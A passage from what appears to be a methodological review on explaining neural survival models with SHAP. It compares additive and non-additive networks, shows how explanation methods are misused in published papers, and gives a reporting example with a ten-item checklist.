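The additive network scored seven points lower than the non-additive one in the simulation with a strong interaction, half a point lower on SEER and the same on FLCHAIN. Losing half a point may be acceptable in exchange for exact plots, but an analyst can find out how much is lost only by training both networks.

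Alabdallah and colleagues also measured stability as the largest change in an explanation between similar patients, relative to the distance between them. CoxSE and an additive version with the same penalty were more stable than CoxNAM or DeepSurv explained with SHAP. The comparison favours CoxSE because its explanations are weights, whereas SHAP values are contributions. Even in a linear model, where the weights are constant, a SHAP value changes whenever its covariate does.

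The weights are also hard to interpret because a weight can differ from the slope of the log-risk. For a log-risk of 3x², the weight must be 3x to give the right prediction, but the slope is 6x. In the simulation with squared terms, tuning set the penalty's strength to 0.000003, compared with 0.5 for the linear data, so the penalty did little to push the weights towards the slopes.

CoxNAM ranked the covariates wrongly in the linear simulation, although it predicted as well as the other models. Alabdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that additive models do not guarantee correct explanations. A more likely cause is that they averaged the absolute height of each curve without centring it. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes these averages but not an additive network's predictions. SHAP removes such constants, and the linear simulation was the only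 case in which CoxNAM's own ranking differed from its SHAP ranking.

Correlation remains a problem for all these designs. Van Ness and Udell note that correlated covariates can dampen each other's plots. An additive network's curves are exact for that network, but another fit could divide the effect of two near-duplicate blood tests differently, so it is still necessary to refit the model and group correlated covariates.

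### What papers do with SHAP

Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction. In 42%, researchers drew conclusions about the data, not just the model, and the wording was ambiguous in another 15%. They typically claimed that a covariate has a positive impact on the outcome, or that managers should increase it. Three quarters of the papers with clear misuse appeared in leading journals. These figures come from business research and may not apply to survival studies, but the infant study described earlier made similar claims about treatment thresholds.

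*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most commonly SHAP. Most studies used SHAP only to rank covariates over the whole cohort, and few connected the explanations to a treatment decision.

### What to report

A short paragraph can give readers most of what they need to interpret a plot. This one is for an invented study:

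> The SHAP values explain a DeepSurv network's predicted log-risk, which is constant over follow-up. Positive values mean a higher predicted hazard of death. On 500 held-out patients, the C-index was 0.71 and the calibration slope was 0.97. KernelSHAP used all 1,024 coalitions of the ten covariates. It filled in absent covariates with values from a random sample of 200 training patients, regardless of the known covariates' values (marginal SHAP). The SHAP value for age rose after 70 in all 50 bootstrap refits. In individual curves, predicted hazard also rose with age for 96% of patients. These results describe the network and do not estimate the effect of ageing on survival.

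For a survival probability, the paragraph would also need the time point, such as five years, and a note that positive SHAP values mean better survival.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses additive attributions:

- the model and the output explained
- the definition and grouping of covariates, and any changes made for display
- the background data
- the value function
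- the sampling method
- the mathematical properties that the method satisfies
- the error, random seeds and number of samples
- a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when the network's weights are random
- one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability
- the known problems that apply, such as correlated covariates

The model paragraph leaves out the random seeds, the sanity check and a numerical measure of faithfulness, which could go in a supplement. The checklist covers images and text as well as patient records, so it has no items for the time point, the direction of the event or censoring. It also has no items for held-out performance or a statement of the claim. Even the paper's own example, a tree model for credit risk, includes a faithfulness score but no stability measure.

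Published methods sections vary in how much they report about SHAP calculations. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of septic shock, reports the estimator, the seed, the numbers of background patients (100) and explained patients (300), and the meaning of a positive value. It also states that it does not claim causal effects. Huang and colleagues, in the study of infants on breathing support, report the estimator and the log-hazard scale but not the background data. Stating what a positive value means for the baby might have exposed their misreading of the sign.
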